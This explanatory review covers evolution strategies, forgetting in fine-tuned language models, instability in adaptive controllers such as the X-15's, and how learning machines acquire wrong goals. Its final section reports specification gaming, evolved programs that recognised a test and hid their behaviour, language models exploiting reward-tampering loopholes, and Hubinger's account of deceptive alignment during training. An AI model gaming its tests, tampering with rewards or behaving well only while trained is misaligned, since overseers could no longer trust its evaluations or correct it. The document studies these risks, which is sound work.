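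Rewarding variety can help a population find a solution again after the task changes. Nisioti and colleagues also changed the task in DeepSea, a maze in which only one path earns a reward, by switching which action moved the policy along that path. A GA that favoured unusual behaviour found the path again after 57% of the changes, compared with 11% for the ordinary GA. These figures are for the best network in the population. Averaging the weights of such a varied population often produces a network that can't solve the task, so a robot using this method would need a way to identify the best one.

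ES was also sensitive to the size of its alterations. In the simpler environments, it learned reliably only at the chosen size and at three times that size. It failed everywhere at ten times the chosen size.

The largest obstacle for a real robot is the amount of experience required. Each HalfCheetah task took 24.6 million simulated steps. At 20 steps per second, one robot would need two weeks for each new task, whereas the Minitaur adjusted its evolved starting weights in 150 seconds of trials. The experiments therefore show what continual evolution can do in simulation, or perhaps across a large fleet, but they don't show how to make one robot adapt quickly.

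### Evolution strategies for language models

ES has also become a practical way to fine-tune language models (train them further on a particular task). The usual reinforcement-learning method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Like other gradient methods, GRPO has to store gradients and other intermediate results, which takes a lot of memory, whereas ES only has to run altered copies of the model and score their answers.

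Qiu and colleagues report that evolution achieved better results than several reinforcement-learning systems on models with billions of weights, with more stable training and less exploitation of flaws in the score. They used only 30 altered copies of the model per update.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), by Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues, introduced EGGROLL, a version of evolution strategies (ES) that needs less computation. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, and ordinary ES draws a separate random number for each. EGGROLL can instead draw two lists of 4,096 numbers and multiply each number in one list by each number in the other, which produces a change for every weight from only 8,192 random numbers. Under a simplified model of the score, Kaya and Hashemi calculate that this shortcut adds less than 0.1% to the sampling noise in a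 layer of this size.

### The dispute over forgetting

In January 2026, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues challenged the use of ES for continual learning in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. During training, they also tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. With ES, the model nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 updates, but its HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed steady.

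After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. ES changed almost every weight, while GRPO left about 95% of them nearly untouched. Abdi and colleagues blamed the forgetting on these large changes by ES.

Qiu's group replied in May. Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, argued that ES causes a drift in older skills which often reverses, and that GRPO can cause forgetting too. Between these two papers came an independent comparison, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, which trained a model on four tasks in sequence. The three designs differ a good deal:

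| | Abdi and colleagues | Hoy and colleagues | Schweighofer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of main model (weights) | 1.5 billion | 4 billion | 3 billion |
| New tasks | One | Four in sequence | Three, each trained separately |
| Tests of older skills | One | Earlier tasks and two general tests | Six |
| Altered copies per ES update | 30 | 30 | 30, 128 or 256 |

Hoy and colleagues found that a model trained with 300 ES updates per task lost much of what it had learned on earlier tasks. With 100 updates, it stayed about as stable on those tasks as with GRPO. Even so, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the score of the model trained with GRPO rose slightly. On an instruction-following test, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

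They also explained why ES moves the weights so far. Most small changes to a large model make no difference to the new task. In those directions the scores carry no information, so every update adds a small random step. Averaging N random perturbations gives each weight a step with a mean square of α²/N, where α is the step size. Over T updates and d weights, these steps add up to an expected squared distance of

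α²Td/N.

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075, T = 100 updates per task, N = 30 copies and a model with d ≈ 4 billion weights. The formula gives a squared distance of 7,500, so the predicted distance after the first task is 86.6. They measured 87.3. After all four tasks, T is 400 and the predicted distance is 173.2, compared with a measured 173.0. Nearly all the movement was therefore random drift unrelated to the tasks.

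The formula also points to a remedy, because using more copies reduces the drift. Schweighofer and colleagues confirmed this on Countdown. With 30 copies, the model's scores on the six older skills fell by an average of 5.2 percentage points. With 128 copies they fell by 0.6, and with 256 they rose by 0.3. More copies require more computing, so the team also tried a cheaper method, anchored weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly back towards its original value θ₀ after each update. In its simplest form,

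θ ← θ − αλ(θ − θ₀),

where λ sets the strength of the pull. If αλ is 0.01, a weight that has drifted from 0.500 to 0.600 moves back to 0.599. Random drift does not resist this pull, but where a change improves the score, later updates keep renewing it. With 30 copies, the average loss on older skills shrank to about one point, and the gain on Countdown fell only from 45.3 points to about 44.

The reply is convincing about this remedy but less so about recovery. In the run that Schweighofer and colleagues highlight, the HellaSwag score fell by eight points over 300 updates and then returned to its original level. But across three runs with 30 copies, the final score was still 8.2 points down on average, with a standard deviation of 9.0, so a developer could not count on the skill coming back. Over a wider range of models and tasks, the median change in older skills was −2.5 points with ES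 and +0.3 with GRPO. GRPO did cause severe forgetting in one case, when training on logic puzzles damaged the model's arithmetic.

Large weight changes alone don't explain forgetting. Even with 256 copies, ES moved the weights more than ten times as far as GRPO, but the model kept its older skills. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* also reports that large weight changes don't always cause catastrophic forgetting.

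Abdi and colleagues were therefore right about the setup they tested, but its small population and long training made forgetting more likely. Nobody in this exchange has tested anchored weight decay on a long series of tasks. The anchor protects the original model's abilities, and a developer would probably have to move it to protect newly learned skills as well. Schweighofer and colleagues also leave open whether the method preserves safety training.

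The drift formula helps reconcile the results for small policies and language models. In CartPole, Nisioti and colleagues used 512 candidates for a policy with 386 weights. Hoy and colleagues used 30 copies of a language model with four billion weights, so random drift could accumulate in far more directions. The two studies also used different tasks and compared evolution with different methods, so success in one case is weak evidence about the other.

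### Gradient-trained robots that adapt quickly

*Synergies with Reinforcement Learning* notes that evolution is often too slow for real-time learning and often needs more data than reinforcement learning when rewards arrive at every step. Robots can avoid this problem if the slow training is done beforehand, and gradient training can prepare a robot this way too.

Ashish Kumar and colleagues introduced one such method, rapid motor adaptation, in 2021. In simulation, a walking policy first learns using a short summary of conditions such as friction and load, which the simulator supplies. A second network then learns to estimate that summary from the robot's recent movements and commands. On the real robot, the second network supplies the summary instead. If someone adds a load, the legs respond differently to the same commands, so the estimate changes and the gait adjusts in a fraction of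 a second. The robot adapts without a reward or practice trials, and the networks' weights stay fixed.

A network with memory can do something similar without a separate estimate. OpenAI's robot hand, which solved a Rubik's cube in 2019, used a recurrent network trained across many variations of a simulated hand and cube. In the 2026 legged metamachine project, a damaged quadruped adjusts using its last three seconds of sensor readings and commands, an ability that did not come from evolution.

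Robot foundation models, which are large networks trained on many robots and tasks, can improve from experience by changing their weights. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described one called π*0.6. It learned jobs such as making espresso and folding laundry from demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the work it completed in a given time and roughly halved its failures. The company collects the experience and then retrains the model with gradients, so the robot's weights do not change from minute to minute.

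| Method | Experience used to adapt | What changes | Role of evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved starting weights (Minitaur) | 150 seconds of scored trials | Weights | Finds the starting weights |
| Behaviour map (six-legged robot) | About a minute of scored trials | Choice of gait | Fills the map |
| Rapid motor adaptation | About half a second of movement | Estimate of conditions | None |
| Network with memory (damaged quadruped) | Three seconds of movement | Contents of memory | None |
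| Robot foundation model (π*0.6) | A new round of collected data | Weights | None |

The robots faced different problems, so the times can't be used to rank the methods. Rapid motor adaptation works best when the new conditions resemble those varied in simulation. A robot that scores its own trials can find a gait that works without identifying why it works. The main evolutionary experiments also did not test evolution against the strongest gradient methods. Song and colleagues did not compare their method on the Minitaur with a policy that estimates its conditions, and Leung and colleagues trained their recurrent network without the varied simulations that these gradient methods depend on.

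Evolution and gradients can also work together. *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning* describes evolutionary reinforcement learning, in which a population of networks tries varied behaviour and a gradient-based learner trains on the recorded results. The algorithm regularly copies the learner into the population, where it competes with the other networks. On simulated control tasks, the combination did better than either PPO or evolution alone.

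## Why is a fast-adapting machine harder to predict?

A machine that adapts after release is harder to predict because its behaviour comes to depend on experiences its makers cannot know in advance. Fast adaptation makes this worse because it leaves less time to notice a change, and because a learner that takes too large a step can move further from the right answer with every update. Much of the best evidence comes from aircraft, where engineers met these problems long before anyone evolved a walking robot.

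### One test, many possible histories

Let s₀ be a machine's internal state at release, including its weights and any stored memories. Learning from an experience x₀ gives a new state s₁ = U(s₀, x₀), the next experience gives s₂ = U(s₁, x₁), and so on. A test before release measures how the machine behaves in state s₀. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the later sequence of states a trajectory, and argue that testing the system as released cannot reveal it.

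Suppose a delivery robot meets ten kinds of day, such as icy, wet or crowded. If its policy is frozen and it has no memory, ten tests cover them all. If it learns every day, its behaviour can also depend on the order of the days, and 30 days allow 10³⁰ histories. Most of these may lead to similar behaviour, but nobody can test them all.

The robot's actions also affect what it experiences. If it falls on some stairs and learns to avoid stairs, it gets no more practice on them, so an early accident can shape its behaviour for months.

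### Differences that grow, and habits that stick

Two machines that start out almost identical may become increasingly different. If the difference between them doubles every day, a difference of 0.001 grows to about 1 in ten days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would then extend a useful forecast by only ten days. Weather forecasting has the same limit, even for a forecaster who knows the equations perfectly.

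A learning machine can also be hard to predict because it may have several attractors, or stable behaviors it can settle into. For example, a robot might have two equally good gaits, use whichever has scored better so far, and improve with practice. If it stumbles on its first try with gait A, it switches to B, gets better at B and never goes back. Another robot might stumble first with B and end up with A. Watching one of them for a year would not show which gait the other uses.

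Repeated testing only slowly reduces the chance of missing a dangerous habit. If 1% of a robot's possible histories lead to such a habit, the chance that 100 test runs all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and about 300 runs are needed to reduce that to 5%. If the habit takes a month to form, 300 runs add up to 25 years of robot time. The calculation also assumes that histories in the laboratory resemble those in use.

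Pacchiardi and colleagues, who write mainly about language models, present both obstacles as possibilities and say that only experiments can establish how common they are. A machine may have either, both or neither. The simulated running robot whose Hebbian weights returned almost to their old values after a collision was not sensitive in this way, at least to that disturbance. Uneventful runs cannot rule out either problem, however many there are, although a single example is enough to prove that a system has one.

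### Trying things out on a real body

A robot that learns by trial and error has to try actions with unknown results. The Minitaur tried 50 altered sets of weights on each problem, none of them tested beforehand. If one trial in 500 ends in a damaging fall, a robot making 50 trials has about a 10% chance of such a fall, and a fleet of 1,000 such robots would average about 100 falls. A robot with a fixed policy can also fall, but it does not try new movements in order to learn.

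Robots that leave the factory with identical network weights develop different ones as they adapt. Even two Minitaurs carrying the same load could end up with different weights, because hill-climbing picks its changes at random. A manufacturer therefore learns less about any one robot from the rest of its fleet. If a robot with fixed weights injures somebody, engineers can reproduce the fault on any other copy. To reproduce a fault in a robot that was learning, they need a record of its internal state at the time, and the other robots may not share the fault.

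If a system learns only one narrow task, engineers can retest it after each step of learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this impossible for a general-purpose system that learns separately for every user, because engineers would have to test many more tasks on many more versions of the system.

### How fast learning becomes unstable

A learning rule can work perfectly in testing and fail in use even when it has only one parameter. Suppose a robot predicts how fast it will move from the size of its motor command, φ. Its prediction is θφ, where θ is the parameter it learns, and the correct value is θ*. The prediction is therefore wrong by (θ − θ*)φ. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error gives

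θ ← θ − γφ²(θ − θ*),

where γ is the learning rate. Subtracting θ* from both sides shows what happens to the parameter's error:

new error = (1 − γφ²) × old error.

The error shrinks only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which requires γφ² to be between 0 and 2. The table starts from an error of 1.

| Learning rate γ | Command φ | Factor | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
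|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −2.375 | −2.38 | 5.64 | −13.40 | 31.82 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.775 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

With γ = 1.5, a robot tested only with commands of size 1 learns quickly, as its error halves and changes sign with each update. If it later has to climb a hill with commands of size 1.5, the same rule more than doubles its error with each update. The slow learner with γ = 0.1 is stable at both sizes and would stay so until the command reached about 4.5.

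Selecting for fast learning can push a design towards instability. When commands have size φ = 1, learning is fastest at a rate of γ = 1, which removes the whole error in one update. An evolutionary search that used only commands of this size would favour that rate. But at φ = 1.5, the same rate would multiply the error by −1.25 at each update, so the error would grow. Varying the commands during the search would favour a lower rate.

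A simple remedy in this case is to divide each step by 1 + φ². With γ = 1.5, the factor then stays between −0.5 and 1 however large the command. This works because the designer knows exactly how the command enters the calculation. A real machine also has delays, flexible parts and vibrations that its designer has left out of the calculation.

### Settings that drift while the output looks steady

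Adaptive control is the branch of engineering that studies controllers that adjust their own settings while they run. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved several such controllers stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew certain facts about the machine's structure, including how quickly its response fades at high frequencies.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined what happens when those assumptions are slightly wrong. They simulated a simple machine whose response included a component that the controller's design ignored. This component died away about 15 times as fast as the main response, so it made little difference to slow movements. The controller had two adjustable settings, and its performance varied greatly with the signals it received.

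| Command | Outside disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillates 2.6 times a second | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| Oscillates 1.3 times a second | None | No instability |
| Constant | Oscillates 2.6 times a second | Unstable within 75 seconds |
| Constant | Oscillates 1.3 times a second | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable within ten minutes |
| Zero | Constant | Output seems to settle for a long time, then becomes unstable within 20 minutes |

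At 2.6 cycles per second, the machine's response lagged half a cycle behind the controller's signal, so each correction arrived when the machine was already moving the other way and pushed it further off course. A tester who tried only the slower command would have seen nothing wrong, even though that command was slightly larger.

The last two rows are more worrying because the fault builds up unnoticed. The controller changes each setting at a rate equal to a signal w multiplied by the output error e. When a steady vibration appears in both, with c sin ωt as the vibrating part of w and a sin ωt as the error, their product is ac sin² ωt, which is never negative and averages ½ac. The setting therefore keeps moving in one direction for as long as the vibration lasts. With a = c = 0.1, it moves by 0.005 per second, or 3 in ten minutes. Eventually the controller reacts so strongly that it excites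 the component its designer ignored.

A weaker vibration only delays this. Both a and c shrink with the disturbance, so halving it makes the drift four times slower. If a machine failed after ten minutes, a disturbance a tenth as strong would take about 17 hours to cause the same failure, and an afternoon of testing would not reveal it.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on the published algorithms in practice without a safeguard, such as a switch to a backup controller known to be stable. They had been less careful in an earlier version of the paper, writing that instability could result "with high probability" (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983).

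In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström gave a different explanation. A constant command carries only enough information to determine one setting, but the controller was adjusting two. Many pairs therefore fit the data equally well, and a small disturbance can push the controller from one pair to the next. Åström recommended using more informative commands, or switching off adaptation when the data are poor. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that richer signals help but warned that the margin for error could still be extremely small. Åström's point implies that it can be risky for a robot to learn while it is standing still or repeating one easy movement.

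Later researchers found stronger guarantees for some machines. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that a controller can tolerate dynamics missing from its model if a suitable rule keeps its settings within fixed bounds. Their proof covers linear machines whose full state the controller can measure. A legged robot with a neural-network policy is not linear, so the guarantee does not directly apply to it.

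### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. Its tail surfaces had a strong effect in dense air and almost none at high altitude, so the right control settings changed greatly within one flight. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, carried an adaptive system called the MH-96, which adjusted its own gains, the numbers that set how far a control surface moves in response to an error.

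NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the system raised each gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, at the verge of instability, and then held the oscillation below a set size. It did not measure air density to do this. The aircraft responded to the pilot in nearly the same way across most conditions, and pilots preferred the system to fixed gains for flights out of the atmosphere.

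But the gains were often wrong. At high altitude they rose to their maximum, and slack in the mechanical controls delayed their fall when the aircraft came back into thicker air. Large, slow signals could also saturate the electronics and hide the small oscillations that the system relied on, so the system raised the gain when it should have lowered it. On two earlier flights, the pilot briefly lost control in roll because the pitch axis was using all the available movement of the tail.

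The aircraft crashed on 15 November 1967, on the system's 65th flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the following sequence:

1. One minute after launch, the motor of a scientific experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes.
2. Warning lights came on and some of the flight data became unreliable, but ground controllers kept telling Adams that the flight looked good.
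3. The aircraft slowly turned away from its heading. Adams switched to manual control of its small steering rockets, probably misread an instrument that had two display modes, and did not correct the turn.
4. The aircraft went into a spin. It came out after three revolutions, in an upside-down dive.
5. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system became unstable and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed.
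6. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues attribute the accident to the untested experiment, an aircraft design that failed to warn the pilot, and ground controllers who also failed to warn him. The adaptive system, the MH-96, did not start the accident, but they list it as a contributing factor because engineers already knew that it tended to oscillate near maximum gain and its design let a fault in the system interfere with the pilot's control. They also conclude that its oscillations produced the forces that destroyed the aircraft. Adams was supposed to disengage the system when he took manual control, which would probably have prevented the oscillations.

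According to the engineer Jeb Orr (NASA, 2015), these oscillations prevented the aircraft from pulling out of its dive. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) attributes the loss of control to a combination of electrical, control and instrument failures, and to their effect on the pilot's decisions. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident up to then in which a vehicle with adaptive flight control lost its crew.

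The MH-96 contained no neural network and did not build up skills from one flight to the next, so the accident is weak evidence about robots that learn. But it shows how a rule that adapts well in ordinary conditions can do harm when a fault corrupts its signals, even after 64 earlier flights. Orr adds that engineers can predict the oscillation with a pencil-and-paper method from the early twentieth century, and that designers relying only on simulation might have missed it. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* describes a more modern adaptive controller for the same aircraft that accounts for the limits on how far the control surfaces can move.

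### Neural networks that adapted in flight

Later aircraft did use neural networks that adapted in the air. The X-36, a remotely piloted jet without a tail, built at 28% of full size, made two test flights with adaptive software in December 1998, according to NASA. Engineers simulated several failed control surfaces during the flights, and NASA reports that the software compensated correctly each time. The software ran alongside the aircraft's original, proven controller.

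NASA then tested adaptation on a modified F-15 fighter with a pilot on board. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, describes a small network that updated its weights 80 times a second. As in the controllers that Rohrs and colleagues studied, each weight changed in proportion to an input multiplied by an error. The engineers added three safeguards:

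- The network ignored small errors. They set the threshold at 120% of the largest errors seen while flying a healthy aircraft fairly hard.
- An extra term pulled the weights back towards zero.
- Fixed limits capped the size of every weight.

The simulated damage changed how the small wings near the nose responded, which made the aircraft less stable. Without adaptation, a stronger simulated fault cut the phase margin from 47 to 17 degrees. The phase margin measures how much extra delay the controls can tolerate before they oscillate. Adaptation made the aircraft more stable and brought its response closer to the intended one, but the network's weights kept changing with further manoeuvres. The network also adapted to reduce errors, not to increase the phase margin directly, so it would not necessarily keep improving stability once the errors were small.

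The results were less encouraging for a different fault. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes simulated a tail surface stuck in place while two pilots flew in formation. With adaptation, the pilots found pitch easier to control, but the aircraft now tended to rock from side to side as they tried to correct its roll. Their overall ratings did not consistently improve.

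The pilots were adapting too. On a scale where lower is better, one pilot rated the damaged aircraft 6 and 5 on the first attempt without neural adaptation, and 3 and 3 on a later date. The pilots had unconsciously learned to move the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes note that this habit could also have affected how the network's weights changed. A test with one user may therefore be of little use in predicting how the machine will develop with another.

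NASA's Space Launch System, a large rocket, uses a more cautious design. A fixed controller does most of the steering, and an adaptive part adjusts the controller's overall gain. The gain rises when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and falls when the system detects unwanted vibration. NASA tested the design in 2013 by flying an F/A-18 jet through more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. It chose a simple rule so that engineers could still use standard stability calculations.

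### Are fixed policies any safer?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a machine should keep learning after release if it still receives a reliable score and its surroundings are too complex to master beforehand. They point out that hardware wears out, owners and regulators change their goals, new situations arise, and a machine's own actions alter its surroundings. A fixed policy then either gets worse or needs people to intervene. They consider both to be safety risks, so they don't see a fixed policy as a safer alternative.

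In a simulation that illustrates this, the learner has to swing a pendulum's rod upright and keep it there while the hinge slowly rusts. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of the policy and ran it without further learning. Without rust, the later copies did as well as the learner. With rust, the frozen copies no longer pushed hard enough and their performance fell, while the learner stayed close to the best possible score. The pattern held across 30 runs.

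The experiment and several results from robots support the claim that fixed policies can fail as conditions change. For example, a six-legged robot's hand-designed gait barely worked after the robot lost a leg. But Behdin and colleagues' comparison favored the learner. They did not train a frozen policy on a range of friction levels, or give one a memory from which it could estimate the friction, and their learner received an exact score at every step. They acknowledge that a worn sensor could corrupt this score, and limit their argument to cases where the score can be trusted.

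The commercial examples come from software. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, made 21% fewer suggestions after training on users' responses, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Its developer releases a new version about every two hours, which leaves people in charge of each update. Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers updates itself continuously, and brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Before using it everywhere, Lyft tested it extensively by switching back and forth between the old and new systems. These are good average results over millions of small decisions. A poor code suggestion wastes a few seconds, so we can learn little from these averages about a robot whose worst mistake could injure somebody.

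Adaptation can also make a machine's behaviour more predictable, even as its internal settings become less so. Suppose a robot's motor delivers between 70% and 100% of its normal strength, depending on wear. With a fixed command of 1, the robot's speed varies from 0.7 to 1. If the robot learns to multiply the command by the right number, its speed, which is what the owner cares about, is always 1, while the learned number varies from 1 to 1.43. The X-15's adaptive system had this advantage on most flights, and so did the adapting F-15 with the destabilising fault.

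That advantage lasts only while the learning works, and a steady output can hide a growing problem. In simulations by Rohrs and colleagues, the output looked settled while a hidden setting drifted towards failure. NASA's 1971 report mentions a similar drawback of the X-15 system, which compensated so well for changes in the aircraft that pilots missed familiar cues. They generally did not notice when electronic components failed, partly because the gains adjusted to make up for the failures. Anyone supervising an adaptive machine therefore needs to watch its internal settings as well as its performance.

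The choice between a fixed policy and an adaptive one also depends on how quickly conditions change. If a joint rusts over several months, engineers have time to retrain a fixed policy and test the new version before installing it. A robot that loses a leg in a collapsed building may have only a minute or two to adjust, and a fixed policy, though predictable, could leave it stuck.

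## Can a machine that learns come to pursue the wrong goal?

A learning machine can come to pursue the wrong goal if the signal it learns from stops matching what its designers wanted. This has happened in simulations, and language models have picked up unwanted traits from narrow training and from text they read after deployment. It is still conjecture that a deployed model might reason its way to new goals. A goal here means whatever a system's learning or planning pushes it towards, so even a simple robot can have one.

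### Two loops, two objectives

The outer loop selects candidates by fitness. The inner loop needs a signal that the robot can detect while it works, and that signal may differ from the fitness measure. The Minitaur's score, for example, came from a motion-capture system, which a robot working outdoors would not have.

Animals have the same problem. An animal cannot observe how many descendants it will have, but it can feel pain, which usually accompanies an injury. *Learning and evolution* points out that the senses provide a huge amount of information but only indirect evidence of how well an individual is doing. Evolution may be able to turn that information into reward signals that the individual generates for itself.

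Such a signal only has to work in the conditions of the evolutionary search. Suppose a delivery robot's fitness is the distance it covers, and evolution gives it an inner signal that counts turns of its wheels. On the dry floors of the simulator, every turn moves the robot half a metre, so the signal ranks all behaviour exactly as fitness does. After release, the robot reaches a wet ramp. It climbs at 2 metres per second when its wheels grip at four turns per second, but at only 0.5 metres per second when it speeds up to ten turns, because the wheels then slip 90% of the time. The inner signal is still higher at ten turns, so the robot learns to spin its wheels. A robot with a fixed speed of four turns per second would have climbed the ramp without trouble, and one that learned faster would have started spinning its wheels sooner.

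### Inherited goals in an artificial world

David Ackley and Michael Littman tested whether evolution could supply the inner signal. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, they describe an artificial world with plants to eat, trees to hide in and carnivores to avoid. Each agent had two neural networks. Its evaluation network rated the current situation with a single number, and the weights of this network stayed fixed for life. Its action network chose the next move, starting from inherited weights that learning then changed:

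1. The evaluation network rates the current situation.
2. The action network chooses a move.
3. The evaluation network rates the new situation.
4. If the rating has risen, the agent becomes more likely to make that move in similar situations. If it has fallen, the agent becomes less likely to.

Agents that gathered enough energy reproduced, and agents that starved or met a carnivore died. The computer never calculated a fitness score. An agent could therefore inherit a bad goal. If its evaluation network rated carnivores highly, it would learn to approach them.

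Populations that could both learn and evolve lasted longest. Populations that could only learn came fairly close, and those that could only evolve did much worse.

Ackley and Littman then ran one successful population for almost nine million time steps and tracked which genes changed. A gene that matters for survival changes little, because most mutations in it are fatal. For about the first 600,000 steps, the genes that changed least made agents rate plants highly. Later, the genes that changed least made agents approach plants from birth, while the genes for the goal drifted. By then, newborn agents already went to their food, so a wrong rating did them little harm. Ackley and Littman called this effect shielding, because good inborn behaviour shields a bad goal from selection. The population eventually died out.

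This was one population in a toy world, and its extinction doesn't prove that the drifting goals caused it. But the same mechanism could affect evolved robots. Selection keeps an inner goal accurate only while performance depends on it. After a long search in an unchanging simulator, a robot might behave very well and still have a faulty learning signal. The fault would appear when conditions changed and the robot had to learn.

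### Rewards that differ from fitness

An inner goal that differs from fitness can also be useful. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave simulated agents an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and searched for the best reward to put into it. If h(r) is everything that happens to an agent that learns from reward r, the best reward is the r that maximises

the average of F(h(r)) over many environments,

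where F is fitness. The definition doesn't require r to equal F. "Evolved" describes these rewards loosely, because the computer tried a large set of candidates without breeding them.

In one experiment, an agent's fitness was the amount of food it ate, and the food was in boxes. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life, but the best rewards still gave credit for opening them. An agent with such a reward practised on the empty boxes and already knew how to open them when the food arrived. In another experiment, fitness counted only the time an agent was not hungry, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. The best rewards also gave credit for not being thirsty.

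In both experiments the extra reward helps because an agent has limited time to learn, and rewards for eating come too rarely to guide it by themselves. The same agent would waste effort in a world where boxes never held food. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues' maze networks may carry a similar risk. Some had neurons that responded to the bright square marking the goal, and a sunlit window might activate them too, although nobody tested this.

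### When the fitness score is wrong

In the examples so far, fitness has measured what the designer wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases where it did not.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for speed over the ground, expecting them to walk. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed.

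In another case, the behaviour map for Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot had a cell for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground. The team expected the cell to stay empty, but the search filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, so the sensors in its feet correctly recorded no contact.

The third case is the most troubling for anyone who tests machines before release. Charles Ofria was studying small computer programs that copy themselves, and wanted to remove every mutation that made them copy faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The programs still got faster, because they had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Programs evolved that copied faster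 only some of the time, so some of them passed the test by chance. Selection had removed the fast programs that copied faster during the test and kept the ones that didn't, so this behaviour evolved without any plan to deceive.

Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, such as a chance for the player to tamper with the reward or grade its own work. Language models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to.

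### Hubinger and colleagues on learned optimisers

In the systems above, a designer deliberately built an inner loop. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that one could also arise by accident during ordinary training. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for one that scores well on an objective represented inside it. Their argument runs as follows:

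1. Training selects a network for its performance on a range of tasks.
2. On varied and difficult tasks, a network that searches for good plans may do better than one that has stored a response to every situation.
3. Training may therefore produce a network that is itself an optimiser.
4. Training checks only the network's behaviour, so any internal objective that produces good behaviour during training can survive.
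5. In new situations, that objective may call for something the developer did not want.

Freezing the weights would not prevent this, because the search happens while the network runs. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a worse possibility, which they call deceptive alignment. If a model had its own long-term objective, and could detect that it was in training and predict that training would end, behaving well until then could help it achieve that objective.

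A standard example of the gap between training and use, cited in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), is a video-game agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. This supports steps 4 and 5 but gives little support to steps 2 and 3, since a network can run right from habit without searching for plans.

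*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists a hidden optimiser among the ways that training could fail. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for hidden aims, reported in October 2026 that the language model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its later behaviour. That meets only part of Hubinger and colleagues' description of deception, which also requires a long-term objective that the model is trying to protect.

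### The dispute over biological evolution

Hubinger and colleagues use humans as an example. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people use contraception and eat sweets that harm their health. Training might likewise produce models that pursue something other than their reward.

Quintin Pope rejects this comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that evolution shaped the brain's learning process and innate rewards, and that each person's values then develop through a lifetime of experience. Ancestral and modern humans are like two networks trained on different data, so their different behaviour does not show what one trained network will do in a new situation. Gradient descent also directly adjusts the network that acts, whereas evolution can influence a person's values only through genes. Pope concludes that developers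 control a model much more closely than evolution controls people.

Jacob Cannell makes a different objection in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023). He argues that humans have done extremely well in evolutionary terms, since there are now billions of them.

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs modelled on the brain, was one of those who replied. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he accepts that evolution is a poor model of how developers train today's language models, but he thinks the comparison is relevant to a machine that keeps learning by itself. Its programmers would write a reward and a learning rule, much as genes set an animal's innate drives. The machine would then develop its own ideas and plans from experience, without anyone correcting it at each step, and its programmers might not foresee what goals it would end up pursuing.

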